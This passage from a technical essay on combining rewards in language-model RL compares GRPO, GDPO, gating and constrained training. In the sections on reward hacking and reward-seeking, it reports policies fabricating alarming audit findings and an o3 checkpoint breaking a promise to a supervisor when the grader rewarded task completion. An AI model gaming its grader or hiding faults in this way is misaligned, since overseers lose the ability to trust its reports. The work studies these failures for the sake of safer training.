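where a and b depend on the reward model. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero when d is e times as large, which means 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For best-of-several sampling, the gain is gone at four times that divergence. Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early: it limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. As Hahami and colleagues note, a growing gap between the two scores has become the standard sign of reward hacking. The gold model was itself a neural network, however, so the curves can't show errors that it shared with the smaller ones.

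Training runs have since become much larger, and performance doesn't always decline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which an open-weight model made over 100 million attempts at its tasks. Results across the company's evaluations kept improving with more compute and showed no sign of levelling off. But IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which exploitative behaviour became more frequent as models grew more capable, even while they made real progress. A training run with rising benchmark scores could therefore still be in the early rows of the table, where exploits are spreading while average quality is still going up.

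Whether the reward scores outputs singly or compares them also matters. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden faults. They first scored each investigation on its own, either by how concerning its findings were or with a yes-or-no reward on models with a planted fault. The policy hacked both rewards, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target proved more robust, but they also had to include targets with no planted fault to keep false alarms down. When these targets made up half the training, audit quality rose over three passes through the data to 72.7, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and the score for avoiding false alarms held at 99.6.

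The realism of the investigations also rose, from 4.6 to 14.0, although Rosu and Wang didn't optimise it separately. The covariance rule predicts this rise if more realistic investigations also tended to win their comparisons. Unrewarded traits can get worse just as easily.

### Errors with heavy tails

In the example above, the exploit's score was only one point too high. Some signals could have errors with no practical limit, and one such signal can outweigh all the others in a sum.

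The effect of stronger optimisation depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. Their probability falls at least exponentially if the error has a light tail, as in a normal distribution, and more slowly if it has a heavy tail. Suppose the error under the reference policy exceeds any large number z with probability 1/z², so that it is above 10,000 once in 100 million responses. A new policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by at least 100 with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.13. A policy that instead gives responses with errors above a million 0.1% of the time raises the average reward by more, at least 1,000, with a smaller divergence of 0.02. Real quality barely changes under this second policy, because 99.9% of the behaviour is the same. If the error were normally distributed with standard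 deviation 1, a divergence of 0.13 could raise its average by at most about 0.5.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). When the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model. If the error is light-tailed and independent of real quality, weakening the KL penalty also raises real quality. They measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the over-optimisation seen so far, but a new kind of signal could have heavy-tailed errors.

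Giving such a signal a small weight doesn't make it safe. At a weight of 0.01, contributions above any given size become 10,000 times rarer, but their probability still falls as 1/z², so the tail is as heavy as before and eventually outweighs every light-tailed term in the sum. Limiting the signal's range does make it safe. Correctness scores of 0 or 1 and Brier scores are bounded, so they have no tail. The log-sigmoid transform of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, also removes the upper tail, because no term can exceed 0.

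Training can only reinforce responses that the policy produces. This protects short runs from very rare errors, but the protection weakens as runs get larger. In a run the size of Reflection AI's, a response with a probability of one in 100 million would appear about once.

### Policies that track what the grader rewards

An exploit is a flaw in particular responses, but a policy could also acquire a general tendency to work out what will score well with the grader (whatever process assigns the reward) and then produce it. Such a policy earns high reward on every signal. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, its behaviour looks the same as that of a policy with the intended aims.

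In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model follows its grader when the grader and users want different things. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference between the two copies' behaviour. If only the grader's preference had changed, the result would have been ambiguous, because the model might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

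The method was checked on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. A separate version that had learned to cheat on tests followed the grader much more than the original did. The average gap was 86 percentage points for that version and 33 for the original.

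They then tested several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose from early to late in the run, while the gaps between other parties changed little. The most striking result came from a test of honesty, in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task.

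| Stage of training | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Together, the 9% and the 87% suggest that the late model was honest mainly when its training documents implied that honesty would be rewarded. The 9% alone would look like a success for an honesty reward. The gaps between conditions are better evidence than the rates themselves, because the documents also made honesty more prominent, which lowered the early model's rate of broken promises in both conditions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, reports a similar pattern in a second test, about falsifying regulatory reports.

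The trend comes from one training run, and its strength varied between evaluations. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, but the effect didn't appear. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always make a model follow its grader, and it's unclear from these two results what made o3 different.

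The o3 result means that when a model is trained on many signals, a high score on an added honesty or safety signal is weak evidence that the policy is honest or safe. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only change what the model believes its grader rewards. More generally, penalising the visible signs of a fault can teach a model to hide them.

Two works bear on why the tendency would grow during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits in general become more common under reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that expresses the training pressures on a trait as measurable quantities, and tests it on several training set-ups. *Physics of RL*, a post built on a toy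 model, offers the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, even very rare reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose training can raise a strategy's log odds by 10 in total, with each environment contributing an equal share if the strategy helps there. With one environment, a habit specific to it and a general strategy of pleasing the grader both gain 10, so if the general strategy starts 1,000 times rarer, it stays that much rarer. With ten environments, each specific habit gains only 1. The general strategy helps in all ten, so it still gains 10 and ends up about eight times as common as any one habit.

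Combining several signals in one reward doesn't necessarily add this kind of variety. If every prompt carries the same reward for correctness, brevity and format, fixed habits of being brief and following the format will earn it. Pressure to infer which signal applies is more likely to build when the signals change from task to task. For example, if one task rewards honesty and another rewards completion by any means, a policy needs to infer which signal applies because no single habit does well on both.

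## Normalising each reward before or after adding

The calculations so far let reward differences affect the policy at full size, but GRPO divides them by the group's standard deviation. With several rewards, a developer can add the rewards and then divide once, or divide each reward separately before adding. The order affects which responses training favours and how strongly.

### What GRPO does to a sum

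Suppose the policy writes two responses to each prompt, and each response can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns no points and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second response earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is then 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142, so the advantages are unchanged. The second response gets no larger an advantage for succeeding on both qualities than for succeeding on one.

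With two responses, any unequal totals give these same advantages. Larger groups keep the relative spacing of the totals but still lose their overall size. Liu and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the reward signal, and they propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which has three steps:

1. For each reward k, subtract the group mean and divide by the group's standard deviation σₖ, which gives Aₖ = (rₖ − meanₖ)/σₖ.
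2. Add the results with the chosen weights: A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.
3. Subtract the mean of A over the whole batch of prompts, and divide by its standard deviation over the batch.

The third step stops the updates from growing as the developer adds rewards. Some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge without it. It uses the same divisor for every prompt, so it doesn't change the relative size of different prompts' advantages. The table compares the methods at equal weights and leaves this step out.

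| First response | Second response | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither point | One point | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| Neither point | Both points | ±0.71 | ±1 | ±1.41 |
| One point | Both points | ±0.71 | ±0.5 | ±0.71 |
| Correctness only | Format only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GRPO's division can also cancel the weights. If every response to a hard prompt is wrong and the responses differ only in a bonus for brevity, a weight of 0.01 on the bonus gives the same advantages as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in agents that received a small extra reward at each step. Training collapsed at every coefficient tried, over a tenfold range, and the size of the amplified advantages showed no trend with the coefficient. GDPO avoids this because it applies the weights after the division, so a bonus with a weight of 0.01 stays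 small.

### More distinct advantages

Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces more than GRPO, with or without the division, and the gap grows with the number of responses or rewards. This is weak evidence for GDPO, because adding random noise to the advantages would also increase the count. The extra distinctions help only if they reflect something the developer wants.

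One of their examples is also wrong. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on the first reward and (0, 0, 1) on the second, so each has a total of 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they write that GDPO would not. But the second reward is one minus the first, so the two have the same standard deviation. Their normalised values are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every response.

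*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for continuous rewards: GRPO can't distinguish two sets of scores with the same total, whereas GDPO's normalisation can. Within any one group, though, GDPO also computes a weighted sum, with wₖ/σₖ in place of wₖ as the weight of reward k. Responses that tie under these weights still get equal advantages. The main difference from GRPO is therefore that the rewards' relative weights vary from prompt to prompt.

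### Weights that change with every prompt

The new weights depend on how many responses succeed. If one response in 16 meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is 0.25 and that response gets an advantage of 3.75. If eight meet it, each of those eight gets 0.97. (Code that divides the sum of squared deviations by 16 instead of 15 gives 3.87 and 1.) Likewise, if 15 meet it, the one that fails gets −3.75.

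Suppose eight of 16 responses are right and all but one have the required format, and the exception is a right answer. With equal weights, the advantages before any batch step are:

| Response | How many | Total reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good format | 7 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Wrong, good format | 8 | 1 | −0.85 | −0.72 |
| Right, bad format | 1 | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 |

GRPO penalises a wrong answer and a badly formatted right answer equally, as equal weights would suggest. GDPO penalises the badly formatted right answer almost four times as heavily as a wrong answer. This may suit a developer whose software can't read badly formatted answers, but it's strange if correctness matters more. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also re-weights rewards by their variance, so that they all contribute evenly to the update. Giving rewards even influence is also a choice of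 priorities, which may not match the developer's.

With yes-or-no rewards, the distortion is limited. In groups of 16, a reward's effective weight can vary by a factor of about 2.1. For groups of eight, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives a factor of 1.51. The effective weight of a fractional reward can vary far more. The paper trains a model to recommend lists of items, with a reward based on the share of people who named something on the list. If one list in a group contains an item that only one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain nothing anyone named, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item.

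In one run of Llama-3.2-3B with this fractional reward, the KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A run on another model, with a control on list length, trained normally, so the paper treats the amplification as a worst case. These runs used a single reward, but GDPO applies the same division to each of its rewards.

Normalising each reward before adding can amplify noise, especially in a reward that the policy has nearly mastered, because most of its remaining variation may be noise. In a four-response example from *SAW*, GDPO's normalisation turns fluctuations of ±0.05 in such a reward into ±1.41. A real success on the other reward becomes 1.73, and adding the two puts two responses in the wrong order. GRPO ranks them correctly, but it fails in another example, where noise of 0.03 cancels an equally small real signal when the rewards are added, before normalisation.

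### Liu and colleagues' experiments

The first test was tool calling, in which the model must choose a function and fill in its arguments. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was either 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 100 steps, with four responses per question, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
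|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 39.2% under GRPO to 40.9% under GDPO, and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0% to instability from no longer dividing by the standard deviation. The different scales of the two rewards may be a better explanation. Within a group, the division doesn't change how much GRPO weights correctness relative to format. Across groups, it makes advantages similar in size whether the responses differ in correctness or only in format. Without it, a group that differs only in format has advantages of at most 0.75, while differences in correctness can produce advantages several times larger, so the format signal could be lost among the correctness updates. Training without the division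 but with correctness rescaled to run from 0 to 1 would test this, but the comparison has no such run. GDPO rescales both rewards, so its lead over the undivided version could come from the common scale alone.

The second test used competition mathematics, with one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME:

| Model | Accuracy before | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before | GRPO | GDPO |
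|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on every model, but no model was more accurate after training than before. On the smallest model, GDPO made responses much shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, while GRPO lowered it by 6.7 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so GDPO's 2.3-point gain over GRPO on Qwen3-4B amounts to less than one problem.

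Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all fifteen. GDPO's changing weights may explain why it improved length more consistently than accuracy. Both methods earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, so overlong responses became rare, and GDPO gives a rare failure a large negative advantage. The longest responses in each batch kept getting shorter under GDPO, whereas under GRPO they grew sharply after about 400 steps and the correctness reward declined.

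Liu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on coding with three rewards: the share of tests passed, a length reward given only for fully correct code, and a reward for running without errors. GDPO's pass rates were within 0.7 points of GRPO's on all four benchmarks, and its bug rates were 0.7 to 2 points lower.

### Other tests of GDPO

*SAW* repeats the tool-calling comparison with a later version of the benchmark. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO and GDPO on coding with seven weighted rewards. Both papers propose their own methods and use GRPO and GDPO as baselines, so neither team had an obvious reason to favour one baseline over the other.

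| Test | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, *SAW* | 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.82% |
| Tool calling, *SAW* | 3 billion | 36.27% | 35.58% |
| Coding, *CorrGRPO* | 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% |
| Coding, *CorrGRPO* | 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% |
| Coding, *CorrGRPO* | 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% |
| Coding, *CorrGRPO* | 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% |

GDPO scores higher than GRPO in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three, and is about a third of a point higher on average. Most of the gaps are small enough to be noise. For example, on the benchmark that matches the coding models' training data, three of the four differences are just one problem out of 228.

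*SAW* tries to correct GDPO's treatment of nearly mastered rewards. It divides each reward's standard deviation over the batch by the reward's mean, and weights the normalised rewards in proportion to the result. A reward that has become nearly uniform therefore loses most of its influence. With this weighting, GDPO's accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 35.58% to 36.62%, slightly above the 36.35% that GRPO reached with the same weighting.

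CorrGRPO, from Hu and colleagues, keeps the plain sum and changes only GRPO's divisor. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms, so GRPO's advantages shrink when rewards rise and fall together and grow when they conflict. Since rewards with large ranges dominate this calculation, CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale. It had the best average at all four model sizes, with 51.49% on the largest. All responses in a group still share one divisor, so the method changes how much each prompt influences training but not how its responses rank.

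Ye and colleagues report a clearer success for GDPO. They trained models to caption images, with continuous rewards for accuracy, coverage and writing quality, and found that GDPO's normalisation improved on GRPO's. Their largest gains, such as 13.6 points on a caption benchmark, are measured between the model before training and the complete method, so they also include the effects of the rewards and of a rule about length.

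The least favourable evidence comes from a search agent built on Qwen3-4B. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four attempts to normalise the agent's rewards separately. Verma also calls the method GDPO but notes that it is a different variant from Liu and colleagues' algorithm. The first version used five signals: answer overlap, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions.

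None of the four versions beat the earlier single-reward agent. The first failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory around step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. Verma thinks normalisation diluted the correctness signal. This is plausible, because correctness was only one of five equally weighted signals with the same standard deviation. Verma adds that the signals were correlated, so their updates partly cancelled. That could apply to correctness and cost, because more searching improves answers but raises cost. Signals that improve together would instead reinforce each other.

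But the single-reward agent had other advantages. Its behavioural rewards depended on correctness, and it used a separate technique to keep the policy from becoming too repetitive. Verma gives no best scores for the first two failed versions, and the third stopped partly for lack of memory. These runs show how dilution might happen, but they can't establish that separate normalisation caused all four failures.

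### Overconfidence about chance events

Losing the size of reward differences is especially harmful when the reward is for calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied models that predict chance events, such as the result of a biological experiment. Each response states a probability, and all responses in the group are scored against the same recorded outcome. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the response gave to that outcome, which is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

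Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one response states 0.7 while the other states 0.9.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | GRPO advantage of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 70% | −0.357 | −0.105 | +0.707 |
| Doesn't happen | 30% | −1.204 | −2.303 | −0.707 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.765 | +0.283 |

Stating 0.9 gets a lower reward on average, because the rare misses are penalised so heavily. But normalising two responses leaves only the sign of their difference, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a heavy penalty counts no more than a slight gain. The response stating 0.9 gets the higher reward 70% of the time, so training favours it. The Brier score would give the same advantages for the same reason.

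In larger groups the bias is subtler. Bereket and Leskovec compare the typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens (σ₁) with that when it doesn't (σ₀). If most responses state probabilities above 0.5, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁, so GRPO shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the rewards for it. The policy then becomes more confident, which increases the bias further.

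The first test used simulated events. Training with GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available probability for events with less than a 50% chance of happening, and to the highest for more likely events. In the next test, Qwen3-4B was trained to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

| Method | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
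|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was nearly the same for all three, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. The evidence that the division causes the miscalibration is strong, because removing the division fixed calibration in both experiments. In the simulation, changing how strictly the algorithm clipped its updates made almost no difference. All the training runs used the logarithmic reward. For the Brier score, Bereket and Leskovec only calculated the advantages, which showed a similar bias.

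When a model reports confidence in its own answer, some responses in a group may be right and others wrong. But if every response gives the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, as with a chance event. Correctness then doesn't vary within the group, so the calibration reward alone determines the advantages. GDPO has the same bias in this case, because it divides the calibration reward by its group standard deviation before the batch step. Giving the confidence tokens a separate advantage wouldn't remove the bias if that advantage were also divided by the group standard deviation.

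### Dividing over the batch instead

Without any division, the rewards again have unequal scales, which may be why the tool-calling model failed to keep to its format. A developer could instead divide each reward by its standard deviation over the whole batch and then add the results. This puts the rewards on a common scale without changing their relative weights from prompt to prompt. It also keeps a severe miss larger than a slight win, because both are divided by the same number.

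*SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to normalise over the batch rather than within each group. It shows that, for one class of algorithms that treat each response as a single action, dividing by a group's own spread breaks a guarantee that updates improve the policy. The paper's own method normalises over the batch, which preserves the conditions for such a guarantee. GDPO also normalises over the batch in its final step, but only after dividing by the spread within each group.

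In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue for dividing rewards by their standard deviation on each prompt. For a correctness reward of 0 or 1, they show that the reward's variance on a prompt limits how sharply the training objective can curve. Where the variance is low, the policy can safely take larger steps, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that dividing gives a better bound on training speed if the standard deviation averages less than 0.4 over prompts and training steps. A prompt that the policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5, so the proof does not establish a benefit while every prompt stays in this range, which many developers select for training.

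In the mathematics experiments, using a separate divisor for each prompt beat both using one divisor for all prompts and not dividing at all on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, there was no statistically significant difference. These runs used only one reward, so they don't show how division affects the relative weight of several rewards. The recommendation experiments in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gave mixed results. Training on the fractional reward kept improving with batch-level scaling, but per-group scaling still gave better results on the 2-billion-parameter model.

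## Gates and constraints instead of weights

A weighted sum works poorly when one signal is much easier to raise than another. In the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, the smallest model maximised the easier length reward first, and its correctness dropped while it learned to stay within 4,000 tokens. Correctness dropped under both GRPO and GDPO, but later recovered more under GDPO.

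Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1, and saw a clear effect only at a length weight of 0.25. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of overlong AIME responses only from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO and from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO. At 0.25, the share was 3.9% under GDPO and 4.9% under GRPO.

A likely reason is that on problems the policy never solves, only the length reward differs between its responses, so any positive weight on that reward pushes the policy to write less. A smaller weight may slow this down, but the policy still ends up writing short responses if training is long enough.

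### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

As a formula, a gated reward with threshold t is

gated rₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues gated length on correctness, so a short response earns the length point only if its answer is right.

| Response | Plain total | Gated total |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
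| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Wrong answers now earn nothing by being short, and a problem that the policy never solves no longer pushes it to write less. These are the AIME results for GDPO on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Weight on length | Accuracy, plain | Over the limit, plain | Accuracy, gated | Over the limit, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 54.4% | 1.5% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
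| 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

With equal weights, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The gain is only one or two of the 30 AIME problems, but average accuracy over five benchmarks also rose by about 1.5 points. On MATH, an easier benchmark, only 1.4% of gated responses were too long, which fits the idea that the gate relieves the pressure mainly on hard problems.

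It's less clear that a gate is better than a very small weight. None of the plain runs ended with as many long responses as the gated ones, so the extra accuracy may come simply from letting the model write more. A plain run with a weight of 0.1 or less would help settle this.

Liu and colleagues also found that changing the weights has more predictable effects once the gate is in place. Each cut in the weight raised the share of long responses on AIME, but under GDPO nearly all of the rise came from the first cut. They report that GRPO gained no meaningful accuracy from the gate. This held at equal weights, where its average over the five benchmarks stayed at 68.3%, but at a weight of 0.25 gated GRPO averaged 70.6%, close to GDPO's 71.2%.

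### Why the same gate ruins calibration

A developer might want to treat calibration in the same way and pay for accurate confidence only when the answer is right. Suppose the calibration reward is 1 minus the Brier score, 1 − (c − a)², and wrong answers get nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for stating c is

p(1 − (1 − c)²).

This is highest at c = 1, whatever p is. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

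| Stated confidence | Reward paid on every answer | Reward paid on right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.153 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.252 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

Wrong answers are the only evidence against high confidence, and the gate excludes them from the calibration reward. Choosing a different proper scoring rule doesn't help, because the policy's confidence would still be scored only when its answer is correct, and full confidence gets the best score on correct answers.

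A softer gate does less damage but still distorts. If errors in confidence count fully on right answers and only a fraction g as much on wrong ones, the best number to state is

c = p / (p + g(1 − p)).

With g = 0.5, a model earns the highest expected reward by stating 67% confidence in an answer that is right half the time. A gate on format is much safer, because a well-formatted answer can be right or wrong. With this gate, the best confidence to state is the probability that a well-formatted answer is right.

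### A limit in place of a weight

With a constraint, a developer might maximise correctness while keeping the average response within a budget of B tokens. The usual method is to charge for length and let the algorithm adjust the price, which is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, give each response the reward

r − λ · max((length − B)/B, 0),

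and after each batch they update the multiplier:

new λ = λ + η(average length/B − 1), but never below 0.

The multiplier λ rises while the average is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens, the step size η is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.

| Batch | Average length | Change in λ | New λ | Reward for a right answer of 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
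| 2 | 2,600 | +0.15 | 0.40 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1,800 | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.825 |

Without the max in the reward, responses already under budget would earn more by being even shorter. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried leaving it out, the policy's responses became extremely short. They also capped λ at B/(longest allowed length − B). With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. With λ at 1, a right answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong answer within budget, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a right one.

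A multiplier is a weight that the algorithm chooses. Since the frontier of average scores doesn't bend inward, for any achievable limit there is in principle some fixed weight that leads to the same best policy. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries, shows that for a neural network the size of any mismatch between the two approaches depends on how well the network can represent arbitrary policies. The practical advantage of a constraint is that developers can set a token limit more easily than they can decide how much accuracy a token is worth.

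Constraints are also compatible with calibration. If the developer caps the average Brier score, the policy maximises correctness minus λ times the Brier score, where λ is the constraint's multiplier. For any λ above 0, the best confidence for a given answer is p, the probability that the answer is correct. But once the average is well below the cap, λ falls to 0, and nothing rewards accurate confidence until the average goes over the cap again.

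### Early work on safety and over-optimisation

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to helpfulness and harm. Annotators judged the two separately, and the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, where a cost above 0 meant a response was harmful. They wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below 0. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead. The average can stay below 0 even when some responses are very harmful. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1. The researchers added an adjustable margin to the limit to control how often harmful responses occur.

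*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, writes out a multiplier update in the same style:

new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost above the limit).

With this rule, λ never reaches 0, and it changes faster when it is large. The method also divides the training losses by 1 + λ, so increasing λ shifts the update from helpfulness towards safety without making it larger overall.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The constraint can't explain all of this improvement, because each round brought new human judgements and the later ones added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Dai and colleagues better isolated the constraint's effect by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved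 either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both by less than the adaptive multiplier did, according to GPT-4. In theory a fixed weight should be able to match the multiplier, so the multiplier's advantage probably came from adjusting the weight during training, or from reaching a good value between the fixed ones they tried.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to counter over-optimisation. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the response had the same intent as that reply, such as asking a question. For evaluation, they averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity into a score that stood in for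 human judgement.

"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" found that when either of two rewards was maximised alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The paper calls the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. The two rewards were correlated, which moved the peaks, so the researchers fitted a surface to the results of several runs and used its highest point as a joint target. They then trained the policy to stay as close as possible to the original model while each reward met its target. In the version that did best, each reward's multiplier could go negative, so a reward that overshot its target became a penalty. Another version only required each reward to reach its target. It let the intent reward rise above its target and did slightly worse.

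Moskovitz and colleagues found that both versions beat fixed weights tuned with the same number of search runs. The best version also held up better when they trained for three times as long. This makes sense because a fixed weight keeps pushing a reward up after the reward has stopped tracking quality. But to find the targets, a developer needs some access to the true measure of quality, which could be expensive to get from human raters.

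### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

More recent work combines constraints with GRPO. *LACONIC* tested its token budget on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 51.06% to 50.28%, and responses shortened by 52%, from 5,176 tokens to 2,462. A method with a fixed length penalty did worse on both, with 47.19% and 3,277 tokens. GRPO without a length penalty also shortened responses by 33%, so the budget accounts for only part of the reduction. The trained model's average was still above its budget of 2,000 tokens, and it used 3,976 on AIME, so a limit enforced on training prompts may not hold on harder ones.

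Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set limits on how often a policy may break each rule. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they reversed the usual roles by maximising brevity with correctness as a constraint. This is how their method compares with others on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Correct | Average length |
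|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| Constraints, signals added before normalising | 73.1% | 120 tokens |
| Constraints, signals normalised separately | 88.7% | 257 tokens |
| Constraints with PPO | 89.1% | 328 tokens |

GDPO again traded correctness for the easier reward. Constraints alone didn't prevent this, since the constrained version that added the signals before normalizing them did even worse. Girgis and colleagues blame the shared standard deviation, which changes whenever a multiplier does, but dividing by it can distort the balance between signals only across groups, not within one. The comparison also lacks a run with a gated length reward, which would have been a stronger baseline than plain GDPO.

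*HIPO* (2026) applies the same idea to conflicting instructions. It maximises usefulness to the user while keeping the model's obedience to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) above a set minimum. Like the better version from Girgis and colleagues, it computes a separate advantage for each signal and multiplies the constrained signal's advantage by λ.

### When the gate stays shut

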